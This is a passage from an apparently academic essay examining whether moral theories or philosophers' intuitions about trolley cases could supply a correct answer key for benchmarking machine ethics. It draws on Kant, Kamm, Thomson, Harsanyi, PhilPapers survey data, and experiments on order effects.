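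The same footnote attributes to Thomson an argument that the bystander in Switch uses the workman as a means, but she made that argument about Loop. Her test was to imagine that the one person vanishes just before the agent acts. If the agent could then no longer save the five, he was going to use that person as a means. The bystander in Switch could still save them, but the agents in Footbridge and Loop could not. Thomson thought that you may turn the trolley in Loop even though this uses the one person as a means, so she rejected the Kantian explanation.

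In *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, Kleingeld defends that explanation by looking at the agent's practical reasoning. She argues that a bystander who diverts the trolley in Loop *need not* be using the workman merely as a means. Some bystanders still might be, so two people could pull the same lever in the same situation and only one of them might violate the ban. Kleingeld does not try to justify the ban itself, which she treats as a separate task, so her solution could be correct and still not meet LaCroix's condition.

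Other readings of the ban change the answer to Footbridge. Kerstein (2023), in *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, cites a proposal by Ronald Green that you use someone merely as a means only if you use him in a way he could not impartially accept. Kerstein notes that some think a healthy person could impartially accept dying so that five others can live. If so, the ban does not forbid pushing the man. The ban is also only part of Kant's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* entry reports that some Kantians attach far more importance to treating people as ends in themselves. An act can therefore satisfy the ban and still be wrong on other Kantian grounds, so the ban alone cannot establish that throwing the switch is permitted.

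### Kamm's principle of permissible harm

Kamm looks at how the good and the harm are causally related. She starts from a variant in which the five sit on a turntable. You cannot redirect the trolley, but you can swing the five out of its way. When they reach safety, their weight dislodges rocks that kill a man below. Kamm thinks you may do this, because the man's death results from the five being safe.

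Switch is very similar. When nothing else threatens the five, the trolley's moving away is their being safe, not the cause of some later event that rescues them. The harm to the workman therefore comes from something that already amounts to the good. By contrast, if a driver can stop the trolley only with a bomb, and a fragment of it will kill a bystander, the principle forbids using the bomb, because the explosion is a mere means to saving the five and directly harms the bystander. Double effect seems too lenient in this case, because nobody intends the bystander's death. The principle also forbids using a mere means to put a person in harm's way so that the harm will save others, as in Footbridge.

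In Loop, turning the trolley frees the five from the only threat they faced. The trolley threatens them from behind only because you turned it, and the workman's body removes that second threat. Kamm's principle therefore seems to permit turning the trolley, but it would forbid giving it an extra push just to make sure it hit him.

Kamm then gives counterexamples to her own principle. In one, a runaway tractor is also heading for the five. If you turn the trolley, it will kill one person and roll over a switch that stops the tractor. Turning it seems permissible, but moving the trolley away from the five would not by itself save them, because the tractor would still kill them. The principle as she stated it therefore cannot explain why turning the trolley is permissible. Kamm warned her audience that principles in this field usually need revising when a new case comes up, and that even the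 many cases in her lecture would not be enough.

### Thomson's change of mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson withdrew the verdict on Switch that had been her main objection to Foot. Her new argument gives the bystander a third option. He can turn the trolley to the right, where it will kill a workman, or to the left, where it will kill the bystander himself, or he can leave it alone. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

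1. If you can pay the cost of a good deed yourself, you may not make somebody else pay it instead. So the bystander may not turn the trolley on the workman.
2. Morality does not require anyone to give up his life for five strangers. So the bystander may let the five die.
3. In Switch, he cannot turn the trolley on himself. But if he would not have done so anyway, he cannot decently make the workman pay a price that he would refuse to pay.

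Thomson added that even a bystander who would gladly sacrifice himself may not assume that the workman would do the same. The driver differs because he will unjustly kill five people if he does not turn. She therefore came to accept Foot's explanation. According to a summary published by Oxford University Press, this makes the trolley problem a "nonproblem", since there is no longer a difference between Switch and Footbridge to explain.

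Kamm replies that we may often impose losses on others that we would not impose on ourselves. Suppose five people are drowning in one place and one in another, and you have a spare life preserver that could save either the five or the one. You may throw it to the five although the one does not consent to drown, and even if you would have refused to give up a life preserver that you needed yourself. Thomson could answer that this is letting someone die, whereas turning a trolley is killing him, but then her argument would rest on the difference between killing and letting die rather than on the bystander's unwillingness to give up their own life. Shaver, in *Character and the Trolley*, objects to her appeal to the workman's lack of consent, because everyone who judged that the bystander may turn the trolley already knew that the workman had not consented, and most of them still thought five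 deaths worse. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* also argues that she should not have changed her mind.

The two halves of Thomson's 2008 argument would apply differently to a machine. A switching system has no life to give up, so nobody could accuse it of demanding a sacrifice from the workman that it would refuse to make itself. But the workman has not consented to die, whether a machine or a bystander turns the trolley. Researchers who adopted her view would have to decide which half they were relying on.

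### Whether the numbers count

Every principle so far treats five deaths as worse than one, other things being equal. John Taurek denied this in 1977, arguing that each of the five stands to lose only his own life. If we can save either five people or one, he thought, we should toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. Anscombe had partly anticipated him ten years earlier in her reply to Foot. She imagined several people stranded on one rock and a single person on another. If a rescuer rows to the single person, she argued, he wrongs none of the others, because the boat was still used to save someone. She accepted that their greater number was a good reason to go to them, but did not think the rescuer acts badly if he ignores it.

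Taurek was writing about whom to save. Thomson was not certain what he would say about whom to kill, but she thought he might say that even the driver should toss a coin. On that view, no single answer could show whether a machine had acted correctly, since a machine that tossed a coin and one that always turned the trolley could both answer "turn". Testers would need many runs. In 100 runs, a machine that tossed a fair coin would have about a 96 per cent chance of turning the trolley between 40 and 60 times. A machine that gave the same answer every time would fail, although testers would normally welcome that consistency as a sign of stability.

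Threshold deontologists think that killing one person to save n others is forbidden when n is below some threshold T, but not when n reaches it. Foot left room for this view when she declined to conclude that we may never injure one person for the sake of others, "whatever the balance of good and evil". If researchers knew only that T is between 100 and 10,000, they could mark answers to Footbridge with five people on the track or with a million, but not with a thousand. A precise threshold is hard to believe, because one extra person on the track would then turn murder into a permissible rescue. But if the threshold is vague, cases near it may have no determinate answer.

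### Three answers instead of two

The table lists the verdicts for a bystander who must choose between five deaths and one. Some verdicts apply a principle to a case its author did not discuss.

| Principle | Switch | Footbridge | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties not to harm outrank duties to help | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ban on using people merely as means | Not ruled out | Forbidden on most readings | Depends on the agent's reasoning |
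| Redirecting a threat without infringing rights (1985) | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Not making others pay with their lives (2008) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Permissible harm | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Numbers do not count | Perhaps toss a coin | Probably forbidden | Unclear |
| A constraint with a threshold of five or fewer | Permitted or required | Permitted or required | Permitted or required |

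"Permitted" in this table means that an act is allowed, not necessarily required. In 1985, Thomson thought that the bystander may throw the switch but does not have to. A researcher who uses her verdict to make "throw the switch" the only correct answer will wrongly penalise a machine that leaves the switch alone. But if the researcher accepts both choices, no machine can get the question wrong.

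A test made up of such questions would be very easy to pass. Suppose that acting is optional in six of its ten cases and forbidden in the other four. A machine that tossed a coin would score eight on average, and one that never acted would score ten. Never acting would also earn full marks on all three cases in the table under most of these principles, because those principles never require a bystander to act.

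The answer key therefore needs three values. An option is forbidden if it would be wrong to take it, required if it would be wrong not to, and permitted if neither is wrong. The tester should ask for one of these labels instead of what to do. The brick would then score zero, and a machine that guessed would get about a third of the answers right. But this tests the machine's judgments, and a machine that correctly labels pushing as forbidden might still push.

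The answer key must also specify who the agent is, beyond whether he is a driver or a bystander. Kamm thinks the workman on the spur may send the trolley back if he can, even though the bystander was permitted to send it towards him. She also thinks one person in a trolley's path may hold up a shield that deflects it towards five others, but an impartial bystander may not hand him the shield. A bodyguard might be allowed to, because he has a special reason to protect that person. A utility calculus would rank the outcomes the same way for all these agents, so its answer key would not need this information.

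### What a choice does not show

A three-valued answer key still leaves out the agent's reasons. Kamm describes a driver who turns the trolley away from five people only because he wants to kill his enemy on the other track. Another driver turns it to save the five. The second condition of double effect forbids the first driver's act and allows the second's, but both drivers would get the same mark on a test that records only the direction of the trolley.

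Kamm, by contrast, thinks the malicious driver may turn the trolley too, and that intending a harm does not make an act impermissible. T. M. Scanlon similarly holds that a bad intention shows what is wrong with someone's deliberation but does not explain why the act was wrong. If they are right, testers can ignore intentions when marking acts, but double effect is not the correct theory of permissible acts. Someone would have to settle whether they are right before writing the answer key.

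If intentions matter, testers can learn something about them by changing the case. Foot pointed out that if the man on the side track found a foothold and let the tram pass, the driver would not jump off and kill him with a crowbar. A judge who needs an innocent man dead would have to find another way to kill him if the first attempt failed. So a tester could let the man on the side track escape and see whether the machine goes after him, or put the driver's enemy there with nobody on the main track and see whether the machine still turns the tram. This takes several runs, and it assumes that the machine has the same aims in each.

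Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord tried to represent intentions directly in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017). They wrote the doctrine in a formal logic that can express what an agent believes and intends as well as what causes what. Their system approves an act if

- no rule forbids that kind of act,
- the value of the good effects minus that of the bad ones exceeds a set threshold,
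- the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one, and
- no bad effect is a means to a good one.

The system simulated trolley scenarios that psychologists had used to test whether people follow the doctrine of double effect. For each scenario, it needs a list of forbidden acts, a causal model, a number for the value of every relevant effect, the threshold, and a statement of the agent's beliefs and intentions. These inputs contain most of what philosophers dispute. For example, the logic can derive what follows if being hit by a trolley and dying are separate effects, but it cannot determine whether they are separate enough for the doctrine to treat them differently.

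Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also proposed using the system to check machines built in other ways, if those machines expose the relevant parameters. A planning program with an explicit list of goals could expose them, but a chatbot that prints "turn the trolley" does not. If a tester asks the chatbot for its reasons, the reply may not describe how it chose.

People who supply the intentions by hand may bias the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe which found that people's moral judgements influence whether they call an effect intentional or a side effect. An engineer who already thinks that turning the trolley in Loop is wrong may therefore be more likely to describe the workman's death as intended. The system would then return the engineer's own verdict while appearing to derive it from double effect.

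### Virtue ethics and particularism

Virtue ethics is a rival to utilitarianism that does not start from duties. In Rosalind Hursthouse's well-known formulation, an act is right if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. Hursthouse allows that two virtuous people may act differently in the same dilemma and both act well. One courageous and compassionate person might throw the switch, while another might be unable to bring herself to kill the workman. Virtue also includes acting for the right reasons and with the right feelings, so someone who pushed the man and then joked about it would have shown a fault that would not appear in a record of her choice.

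Particularists, such as Jonathan Dancy, deny that morality depends on general principles. They argue that a feature which counts in favour of one act can count against another. Pleasure, for example, usually counts in an act's favour, but not when it is a torturer's pleasure. A particularist can still believe that Footbridge has a correct answer, which a researcher could record. But no formula would produce the answer to the next case, and a detail the researcher had left out as irrelevant might reverse it. The answer key would cover only cases somebody had already judged, and success on them would give little assurance about others.

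### Knowing only that deontology is true

Suppose, finally, that someone proved that there are side constraints on harming people and that consequences alone do not make acts right, without proving which constraints there are. Researchers could not mark answers to Switch, because some of the principles in the table that fit this description permit turning the trolley and others forbid it. They could not mark answers to Loop either. They would have fairly good grounds for marking pushing as forbidden in Footbridge, though they would first have to rule out a threshold as low as five lives and Green's reading of Kant. Footbridge would then be the only usable question, and a machine that always chose to do nothing would answer it correctly.

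Completing the answer key would require a theory that states what counts as a means, whether intentions affect permissibility, how much more a driver may do than a bystander, and how many lives, if any, can override the constraint. A proof that deontology is true would not settle any of these questions. If someone established a theory that did, trolley cases would have correct answers under it, just as they would under a fully specified utility calculus.

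## Whether any normative theory is established, and whether trolley cases could establish one

No normative theory, utilitarian or duty-based, has yet won over even half of academic philosophers.

### What philosophers believe

In late 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take a survey of their views, and 1,785 completed it. On normative ethics, 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32 per cent deontology and 31 per cent consequentialism. Some endorsed more than one theory. Of all respondents, 25 per cent chose only virtue ethics, 20 per cent only deontology and 21 per cent only consequentialism.

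Support for any particular utility calculus must be lower still, because consequentialists disagree about what to add up. Of the nearly 1,000 respondents who gave a view on well-being, only 13 per cent favoured hedonism, on which Bentham built his calculus. Just over half preferred a list of objective goods, and 19 per cent thought well-being consists in getting what you want.

The survey also asked what one ought to do in the two main trolley cases.

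| Answer | Switch (per cent) | Footbridge (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 63.4 | 22.0 |
| Do not act | 13.3 | 56.0 |
| There is no fact of the matter | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Undecided | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| The question is too unclear | 5.1 | 4.4 |

Only about one respondent in twenty said that there is no fact of the matter, so LaCroix's claim that dilemmas have no right answer has few supporters in his own profession. Some respondents disliked the question because it asked what you *ought* to do, which leaves no good answer for anyone who thinks that you may throw the switch but need not. Nine of the write-in answers to Switch in the PhilPapers survey used the word "permissible".

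Consequentialists disagree about Footbridge. Of the 482 respondents who favoured consequentialism and answered the Footbridge question, 230, or 48 per cent, would push. The other 252 include some who were undecided. Among respondents who did not favour consequentialism, 14 per cent would push. A consequentialist can consistently refuse, for example because she is a rule consequentialist or doubts that one man's body would stop a trolley. But researchers could not find out what consequentialism implies about Footbridge by asking consequentialists.

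In 1985 Thomson judged that you may turn the trolley but may not push the man, which is close to the most common pattern of answers. Of 1,401 philosophers who answered both questions, 690 would throw the switch but did not endorse pushing, 370 would do both, 334 endorsed neither, and seven would push but not throw the switch. Among philosophers who took both this survey and an earlier one in 2009, support for throwing the switch fell from 75 to 67 per cent, and opposition rose from 6 to 11 per cent. On PhilPapers' measure, that was the largest shift towards any position in this group. Thomson had published her change of mind in 2008, which may have persuaded some of them, but nobody asked for their reasons.

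This much disagreement shows that training in philosophy does not reliably lead people to the right theory, though it does not show that every theory is false. If one of the three is correct, more than 60 per cent of the respondents did not endorse it.

One philosopher could still have found a sound proof that the others have not recognized. Alfred Wegener was right in 1912 that the continents move, though most geologists thought he was wrong. But an engineer choosing among several rival proofs, each with able defenders, would not know which theory's answers to treat as correct.

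### The best argument for adding up well-being

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick looked for moral principles that are self-evident on careful reflection. He thought that whatever is right for me must be right for anyone in relevantly similar circumstances, that a good is not worth less merely because it comes later, and that from an impartial point of view one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. He concluded that a rational person should aim at the good of all. These principles don't determine how to combine one person's good with another's. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) points out that Sidgwick took for granted that we should add them.

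The economist John Harsanyi supplied the missing argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It concerns prospects, which give each possible outcome a probability. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, rests on four axioms about them:

- **Completeness.** Of any two prospects, at least one is as good as the other.
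- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, it stays better when we mix the same chance of some third prospect into both.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse than B.

If the axioms hold, we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, such that one prospect is at least as good as another exactly when its average utility, weighted by probability, is at least as high. Harsanyi's theorem, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present it, has three premises. The first two are that the axioms hold for what is good for each individual and for what is morally better. The third, which they call Ex-Ante Pareto, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at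 least as good morally, and it is morally better if it is also better for someone.

Their proof uses two people, Ann and Bob, who are about to receive fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. An apple is as good for Ann as a gamble that gives her a banana with probability *a* and otherwise a coconut, so its utility for her is *a*. Likewise, a strawberry has utility *s* for Bob. On the moral scale, bananas for both have value 1 and coconuts for both have value 0. Let *w* be the moral value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and *v* the moral value of the reverse. The aim is to find *x*, the moral value of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob.

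1. Compare two coin tosses. In toss one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In toss two, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.
2. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by Ex-Ante Pareto they are equally good morally.
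3. When Bob is certain to get a coconut, only Ann's good is at stake. An apple is as good for her as a chance *a* of a banana, so giving her the apple has moral value *a* × *w*.
4. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob has moral value *s* × *v*.
5. The value of a coin toss is the average of its two outcomes, so ½*x* + ½ × 0 = ½*aw* + ½*sv*.
6. Therefore *x* = *aw* + *sv*.

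The moral value of the outcome is a weighted sum of what it is worth to Ann and what it is worth to Bob. If *a* is 0.8, *s* is 0.4 and both weights are 0.5, then *x* is 0.6. The proof extends to any number of people. It derives the sum from averaging over probabilities and the premise that only individuals' prospects matter, without assuming at the start that we should add.

A utility calculus that can grade trolley cases requires three more premises. One is that the utilities measure amounts of well-being. The theorem defines them only by how good various gambles are for a person. If caution is part of what is good for Ann, her utility might rise with the square root of her well-being, and applying the theorem would then mean adding square roots. The philosopher John Broome calls this worry the standard objection to Harsanyi. Another premise is that everyone has equal weight, since the theorem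 alone allows Ann to count nine times as much as Bob.

The last premise is that an act is right whenever no alternative offers a better prospect. Duty-based theorists deny this. They can accept everything about the fruit, agree that one death is a better outcome than five, and still refuse to push the man off the bridge. Harsanyi's theorem concerns which prospects are better, so it does not refute their view.

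### Objections and replies

People who care about equality reject step 2 of the proof. In toss one, Ann and Bob either both get fruit they like or both get coconuts. In toss two, exactly one of them gets a coconut, whatever the outcome. Someone who thinks this inequality is bad in itself will prefer toss one, although neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to.

A calculus that gives priority to the worse off breaks Ex-Ante Pareto even when only one person is involved. Suppose a patient can live to exactly 50, or take a treatment with an even chance of death at 25 or at 81. The treatment gives an average lifespan of 53, so it is better for him if his good is his expected years. But if we give priority to early years by taking the square root of each lifespan, as in the earlier example of the nine-year-old on the spur, living to 50 scores 7.07 and the treatment averages 7. The calculus therefore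 favors the option that is worse for the only person affected. Defenders of Harsanyi think this discredits the priority view. Its supporters can answer that they want to protect people from ending up badly off, and that a person's chances beforehand do not compensate him if he dies at 25.

Peter Diamond attacked the Independence axiom in 1967. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it equally. Giving it to either is as good as giving it to the other, so according to expected utility theory, tossing a coin is no better than handing it to the patient on the left. Most people think the coin is fairer. A defender of the axiom can say that unfair treatment is part of the outcome, so the doctor who skips the toss produces a worse one. This saves the axiom, but if we may redescribe outcomes whenever a gamble seems to violate it, the axiom no longer rules out much.

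The best-known objection to adding up welfare across people is John Rawls's claim in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism does not take the distinction between persons seriously. It makes sense to accept a painful operation for better health later, because the same person suffers and benefits. When the man on the bridge dies, the benefit goes to five other people and nobody compensates him.

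A utilitarian can reply with a case in which each person's own interests favour the sacrifice. Suppose that six workmen draw lots each morning, five for places on the track and one for a place on the bridge. If a trolley comes, a rule of pushing the man on the bridge gives each workman a five-in-six chance of surviving, and a rule against it gives each a one-in-six chance. Before the draw, all six have reason to prefer the first rule. Rawls's supporters will say that the man in Footbridge never drew lots, that he was in no danger until somebody considered pushing him, and that a bargain he might have made in other circumstances does not bind him.

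Utilitarianism also seems too demanding. Nine of the philosophers who wrote in an answer to Footbridge mentioned jumping. If the bystander is heavy enough to stop the trolley, a utility calculus requires him to jump when his own death would do less harm than the stranger's. It also requires people in rich countries to keep giving money away until another gift would reduce their own well-being as much as it increased that of others. Many people take this as proof that the theory is false. Utilitarians answer that a less demanding morality also places a burden on people, namely those who die for lack of the money. They add, fairly, that a theory can be hard to live up to and still be true, but this isn't a reason to believe the theory.

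The remaining problem is how to compare populations of different sizes, which Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover because it assumes that the same people exist in every outcome. If the largest total is best, a trillion people with 1 unit of well-being each are better than ten billion with 80 units each, since 1,000 billion is more than 800 billion. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising the average avoids it but has a worse consequence. If everybody alive were in agony at −100, creating more people at −90 would raise the average and so count as an improvement. Some utilitarians accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Others point to proofs that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of a short list of plausible conditions, so any rival theory that ranks populations must also give up at least one of them. A test writer can exclude this problem by stipulation too.

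### A circular answer key

Footbridge itself is another objection to act utilitarianism. If the theory is true, it is right to push the man. It is not right to push him, so the theory is false. Many philosophers find this argument convincing, and anyone who hopes to establish a utility calculus must explain why the second premise is mistaken.

Defenders of duty-based theories face a different difficulty. Suppose someone argues for Thomson's 1985 principle because it fits our verdicts on Switch, Loop and Footbridge. If researchers then use the principle to produce an answer key for those three cases, the key will only repeat the verdicts used to support the principle. If people are wrong about Footbridge, the principle is wrong about it too, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the mistake.

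This circularity would not arise if someone had established a theory from judgements about promises, lies and punishment, and only then applied it to trolleys. Where it does arise, researchers can still measure how far a machine's verdicts match people's, but they cannot present the theory as independent support for verdicts that were part of the evidence for it.

Rawls offered one way to reason despite the circle, which he called reflective equilibrium. You begin with the judgements you are most confident about and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, you give up whichever you are less sure of, until they all fit together. Thomson's work on the trolley problem is an example. In 1985 she was sure about Switch, so she gave up Foot's explanation. In 2008 she was sure that we may not impose on others a sacrifice we would not make ourselves,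 so she gave up her verdict on Switch. A careful philosopher thus reached two different equilibria 23 years apart, and a researcher would have had to know which to trust.

Agreement among judgements is still some evidence that they are true, just as we have more reason to believe a story if four witnesses tell it than if one does. But each witness must have some credibility to begin with, and they must not have adjusted their stories to match. Reflective equilibrium consists in adjusting judgements until they match. A wider version of the method also brings in other beliefs, including beliefs about where our moral judgements come from, so evidence from outside the judgements being adjusted can count against a verdict on a trolley case.

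A more scientific approach could be to build a principle from 30 cases and then check whether it gives the intuitive answer in ten others that the philosopher had not considered. Kamm's runaway tractor was such a test, because it came up after she had formulated her principle and did not fit it. This procedure can expose a principle that was merely tailored to the original cases. But once Kamm has revised her principle to fit the tractor, the tractor becomes part of the evidence, and she needs a new case to test the revised principle.

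Testing a principle on reserved cases also cannot detect an error that affects every case. If people recoil from physical contact whether or not it matters morally, they will recoil in the ten reserved cases too, and a principle that forbids contact will predict their answers very well. Even perfectly reliable verdicts might not establish a theory. Thomson's 1985 principle and Kamm's principle of permissible harm imply the same verdicts in Switch, Footbridge and Loop, so those cases cannot show which principle is correct. Reliable verdicts could still refute a theory. If we knew that pushing the man in Footbridge was wrong, we would know that act utilitarianism was false.

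Harsanyi's argument avoids the circle because none of its premises mentions a trolley. But people accept those premises because they seem right. There are six, three in the theorem and three further ones. A person who is 90 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 53 per cent sure that all six are true. Together the premises imply that pushing the man is right, so if she is also 90 per cent sure that pushing him is wrong, she can be at most 10 per cent sure of all six. Her beliefs are therefore inconsistent. She must lower her confidence in something, and to decide what, she needs to know which of her intuitions is more reliable.

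### How reliable the intuitions are

Philosophers also disagree about this. In the 2020 survey, half counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods, and 29 per cent rejected it.

Joshua Greene and Peter Singer have argued that we should disregard the intuition against pushing. In 2001, Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was "up close and personal", as in Footbridge. He came to think that judgements against such harm usually come from quick emotional reactions, and that utilitarian judgements come from slower, controlled reasoning. In 2005, Singer added an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people could kill only at close range, so our ancestors evolved a strong aversion to doing that. We have no comparable aversion to throwing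 a switch because our ancestors had no switches. He concluded that the difference between our reactions is a product of our past and isn't evidence about right and wrong.

In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), Selim Berker replied that the brain scans are irrelevant to this argument. It depends on the premise that being up close is morally irrelevant, which no scan could show. We have to judge that by reflection, and if we accept it, we can dismiss the reaction without the scans. Berker also doubted that "up close and personal" is what separates the cases. In an example of Kamm's, you save five people by pushing the turntable they are sitting on, which rams into a bystander and kills him. This is about as personal as shoving a man off a bridge, yet many people think it permissible. His last objection is that if evolution discredits our aversion to pushing, it may equally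 discredit our concern for the number of people saved, which presumably has an evolutionary history too.

An experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, helps to judge this dispute. They gave trolley cases to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, who rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Pushing a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar averaged 5.3, dropping someone in front of it through a trapdoor by pulling a lever averaged 4.5, and diverting it onto a side track averaged 3.7. Pushing and dropping both use the victim as a means, so this feature cannot explain the 0.8-point gap between them, which is half the gap between pushing and diverting.

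When asked directly, about 60 per cent of the philosophers said that harming someone face to face is morally no different from harming them less personally, and about a quarter said that it is better. Most therefore rejected the idea that harm is worse when it is personal, although the personal manner seems to have influenced their ratings. Berker is right that an experiment cannot show that contact is morally irrelevant, but it can show that contact affects our judgments when we believe it does not. Nobody could have learned that by reflection alone. The other half of the gap remains without contact, and Greene and Singer need a separate argument to dismiss it.

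### The order of the cases

The order in which people read the cases should not affect their judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that it did, and that it affected philosophers about as much as other people. In the later experiment, people who read the diverting case first gave it an average rating of 3.2, on the good side of neutral, while those who had just read about pushing or dropping gave it 4.2, on the bad side. When diverting came first, 24 per cent rated it the same as pushing, and when it came second, 45 per cent did. So for at least a fifth of the participants, the order determined whether they judged the two acts morally equivalent.

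To try to eliminate the effect, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on the trolley problem or already had a stable opinion about it. Among 99 professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two acts as equivalent rose from 26 to 56 per cent when diverting came second. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that other researchers have since confirmed such findings.

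PhilPapers' respondents showed the same pattern. Among those who would not push in Footbridge and gave a definite answer to Switch, 84 per cent of those who saw Switch first would throw the switch, compared with 67 per cent of those who saw Footbridge first. The organisers checked every pair of questions for order effects, making 9,900 comparisons, and this effect was the most statistically significant. It therefore counts more against trolley verdicts than against philosophers' judgements in general.

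The evidence that the order of the cases also changes people's principles is weaker. In 2012, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading the cases in one order and 46 per cent after reading them in the other. In the later experiment, the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, which is no real difference.

These results help utilitarians less than they might appear to. The rating for pushing hardly changed, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. The order mainly affected the verdict on diverting the trolley, where most people agree with utilitarians. If we discounted intuitions in proportion to how much the order affects them, we would give up the popular verdict on Switch before the popular one on Footbridge, and end up closer to Foot's view.

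### Judging both cases at once

People might do better if they compared the cases directly. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren and Bazerman, 2017) describes experiments in which some participants considered one emergency and others faced two at once. On one line, a switch would open a trapdoor and drop a large man in front of a boxcar, saving five people. On the other, a switch would divert a boxcar onto a side track, killing one man and saving three people. Participants who faced both emergencies had time to use only one switch, and they could also do nothing.

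| Choice | Seen alone (per cent) | Seen together (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one to save five | 41 | 45 |
| Divert to kill one and save three | 75.5 | 18 |
| Do nothing | 59 or 24.5 | 37 |

When participants saw only one case, 59 per cent chose to do nothing rather than drop the man, and 24.5 per cent chose to do nothing rather than divert the boxcar. Diverting was thus much more popular than dropping, but it was much less popular than dropping when participants saw both cases. Double effect permits diverting and forbids dropping, so it supports the option that fewest people chose after comparing the two.

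The share willing to drop the man barely changed with comparison, and more than a third refused to do anything, so these results don't show that comparison turned people into utilitarians. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that their first choice was no longer available. Of 30 people who had said they would do nothing, 19 now chose to drop the man and nine chose to divert the boxcar. When the question was what they *should* do, 18 of 32 chose dropping and 11 chose diverting. Many of these people apparently thought that it was best to harm nobody, but that if they had to kill someone, they should at least save as many people as possible.

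Barak-Corren and Bazerman suggest that people faced with a conflict look for a principle they can put into words. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are easy to state, but few people can explain the difference between intending a death and foreseeing it. This difficulty may be why double effect did badly, but it is a poor reason to think the doctrine false. Most English speakers say "a big red bus" but could not state the rule that makes "a red big bus" sound wrong. Seeing the cases side by side also draws attention to the difference between five lives and three, and may draw it away from how each death comes about. We cannot know which way of presenting the cases leads to better judgements without already knowing which judgements are right.

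Intuitions about gambles are not obviously more reliable, which matters to anyone who would rather rely on Harsanyi's premises. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about disasters such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everybody and otherwise would save nobody. The gamble was chosen by 32 per cent of philosophers when the options were worded in terms of people saved, and by 79 per cent when equivalent options were worded in terms of deaths. People can find general principles like Independence and Ex-Ante Pareto plausible without thinking of any particular gamble. But philosophers attack and defend these principles with examples like Diamond's coin, and their judgements about those examples may depend just as much on the wording.

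## What anti-realist views leave to test

It makes sense to ask which moral intuitions are reliable only if there is something for them to be right about. LaCroix and Luccioni object that researchers who benchmark ethics take this for granted. Their argument has five steps:

1. A benchmark compares a system's answers with a ground truth.
2. A benchmark for ethics therefore needs a ground truth about ethics.
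3. There is a ground truth about ethics only if moral realism is true.
4. Philosophers disagree about moral realism, and AI researchers have not defended it.
5. So researchers are not entitled to assume that they can benchmark ethics.

LaCroix and Luccioni also draw a stronger conclusion, that benchmarking ethics is impossible. That would follow from steps 1 to 3 if moral realism were false, but they don't argue that it is false, and they write that this is not the point. People who haven't shown that moral facts exist shouldn't claim to benchmark against them, but such facts may still exist. Their other reason for the stronger conclusion is the long-tail argument, which concerns rare situations rather than metaethics.

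In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. Cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs and so can be true or false, had 69 per cent support, and non-cognitivism had 21 per cent.

However, this kind of disagreement does not always matter to a test. In the same survey, 15 per cent favoured anti-realism about science, but a hospital can test its tumour software without refuting them, because they read biopsies the same way as everyone else. A dispute about the nature of a subject affects a test only if it would change the answer key or leave it empty. Moral anti-realists disagree about whether anti-realism would do either.

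### Error theory

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued that there are no objective values. He thought that people who call an act wrong implicitly claim to be pointing to something objectively prescriptive, a feature of the world that directs us whatever we want. He concluded that they are in error, because nothing has such a feature. On the usual reading, this makes every ordinary moral judgement false. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Error-theory and fictionalism* gives the example of "It is right to help those in distress", which would be false because nothing has the property of rightness.

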